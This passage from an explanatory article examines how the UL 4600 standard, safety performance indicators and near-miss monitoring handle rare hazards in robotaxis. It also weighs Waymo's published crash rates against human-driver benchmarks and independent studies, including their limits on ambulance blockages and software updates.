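UL 4600 addresses the hazards that developers miss. Koopman and Widen point out that under ISO 21448, developers should have reached acceptable risk by the first release, while UL 4600 allows for substantial uncertainty at that point. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether a claim in the safety case still holds, and a process for using problems found on the road to improve the design.

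An indicator for school buses could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passes three of them. If a software update raised this to 15, the company would know within days, because a count that high would occur by chance less than once in a million weeks. Waymo's faulty 2025 release was in wide use for about two months before every car had the fix, and an indicator with a tight threshold might have shortened that by weeks.

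Feedback works less well for rare hazards. In the example with 10,000 kinds of hazard, a fleet that drives two million miles a week has about 20 dangerous events a week, but each kind recurs only about once in ten years. Fixing a hazard within a week instead of a month therefore prevents almost no events. The fixes still add up, and the rate of dangerous events would halve after about seven years at that mileage.

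Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest responding to near misses before a similar case hurts somebody. If each kind of hazard produces a harmless near miss once in ten million miles, driving that far would reveal 63% of the kinds instead of 1%. But the company has to recognise the near misses, and a car that misinterprets a scene may not record anything unusual.

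They also warn that hazards can arrive together. A storm, Halloween costumes or a clock change can affect a whole fleet on the same day. Monitoring depends on little harm occurring between the first event and the repair, and the stalled fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan show how quickly that condition can fail. Repairs can also introduce new faults.

UL 4600 does not set a limit on illegal passes. The developer writes the safety case and defines "safe" in it, so the value of the monitoring depends on the thresholds the developer chooses and on whether outsiders can see them.

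### Overall crash rates

Developers often respond to criticism of particular failures by citing their overall record. Waymo, for example, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
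| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

These rates correspond to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. The rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was 93% lower. Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports and human drivers' crashes from police records. It adjusts the human rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

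Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The result has held as the fleet grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles.

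Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles of driving. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

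Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California by November 19, 2026. Without data on the miles each company drove, this count mostly shows that Waymo has the largest fleet.

Both comparisons leave out freeways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and that robotaxis often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by about as much. Another objection is that a new robotaxi has better safety equipment than the average car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent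 model years. The study, which Waymo worked on with the reinsurer Swiss Re, had not yet passed peer review.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause two or three over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 7% chance of causing none.

For collisions, these results are a substantial answer to the heavy-tail argument, since rare hazards have evidently not cancelled out the benefit of eliminating drunk driving, speeding and phone use. However, a lower crash rate does not imply that robotaxis block fewer ambulances. Waymo also counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle, so it excludes a driver who swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist. Police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the comparison is fair,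 but it does not measure this harm.

Ambulance blockages are unlikely to reverse the overall result unless they are far more common or more harmful than anyone has reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars blocked an ambulance once per million miles, or 271 times in total. If one blockage in 100 led to serious harm, that would add about three cases to the three serious crashes, compared with 55 avoided. About one blockage in five would have to cause serious harm to cancel the benefit.

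Waymo's cars can still break a constraint even if they prevent crashes, because the pedestrian a car avoided hitting and the patient in a delayed ambulance are different people. Waymo uses its safety case and the checks before each release, not crash data, to decide what is safe enough.

The totals can also miss failures within a crash. Waymo records the worst injury in the whole sequence, so a car that seriously injured a pedestrian and then dragged her would count once, the same as a car that hit her and stopped. Judging the pullover would require examining the seconds after impact separately.

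Software updates raise a similar problem. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists frequent updates among the reasons past miles may not predict future ones. Waymo's published totals combine all of its software releases. According to Waymo, the update behind the school bus recall led to no collisions, so it would not show up in the crash rates.
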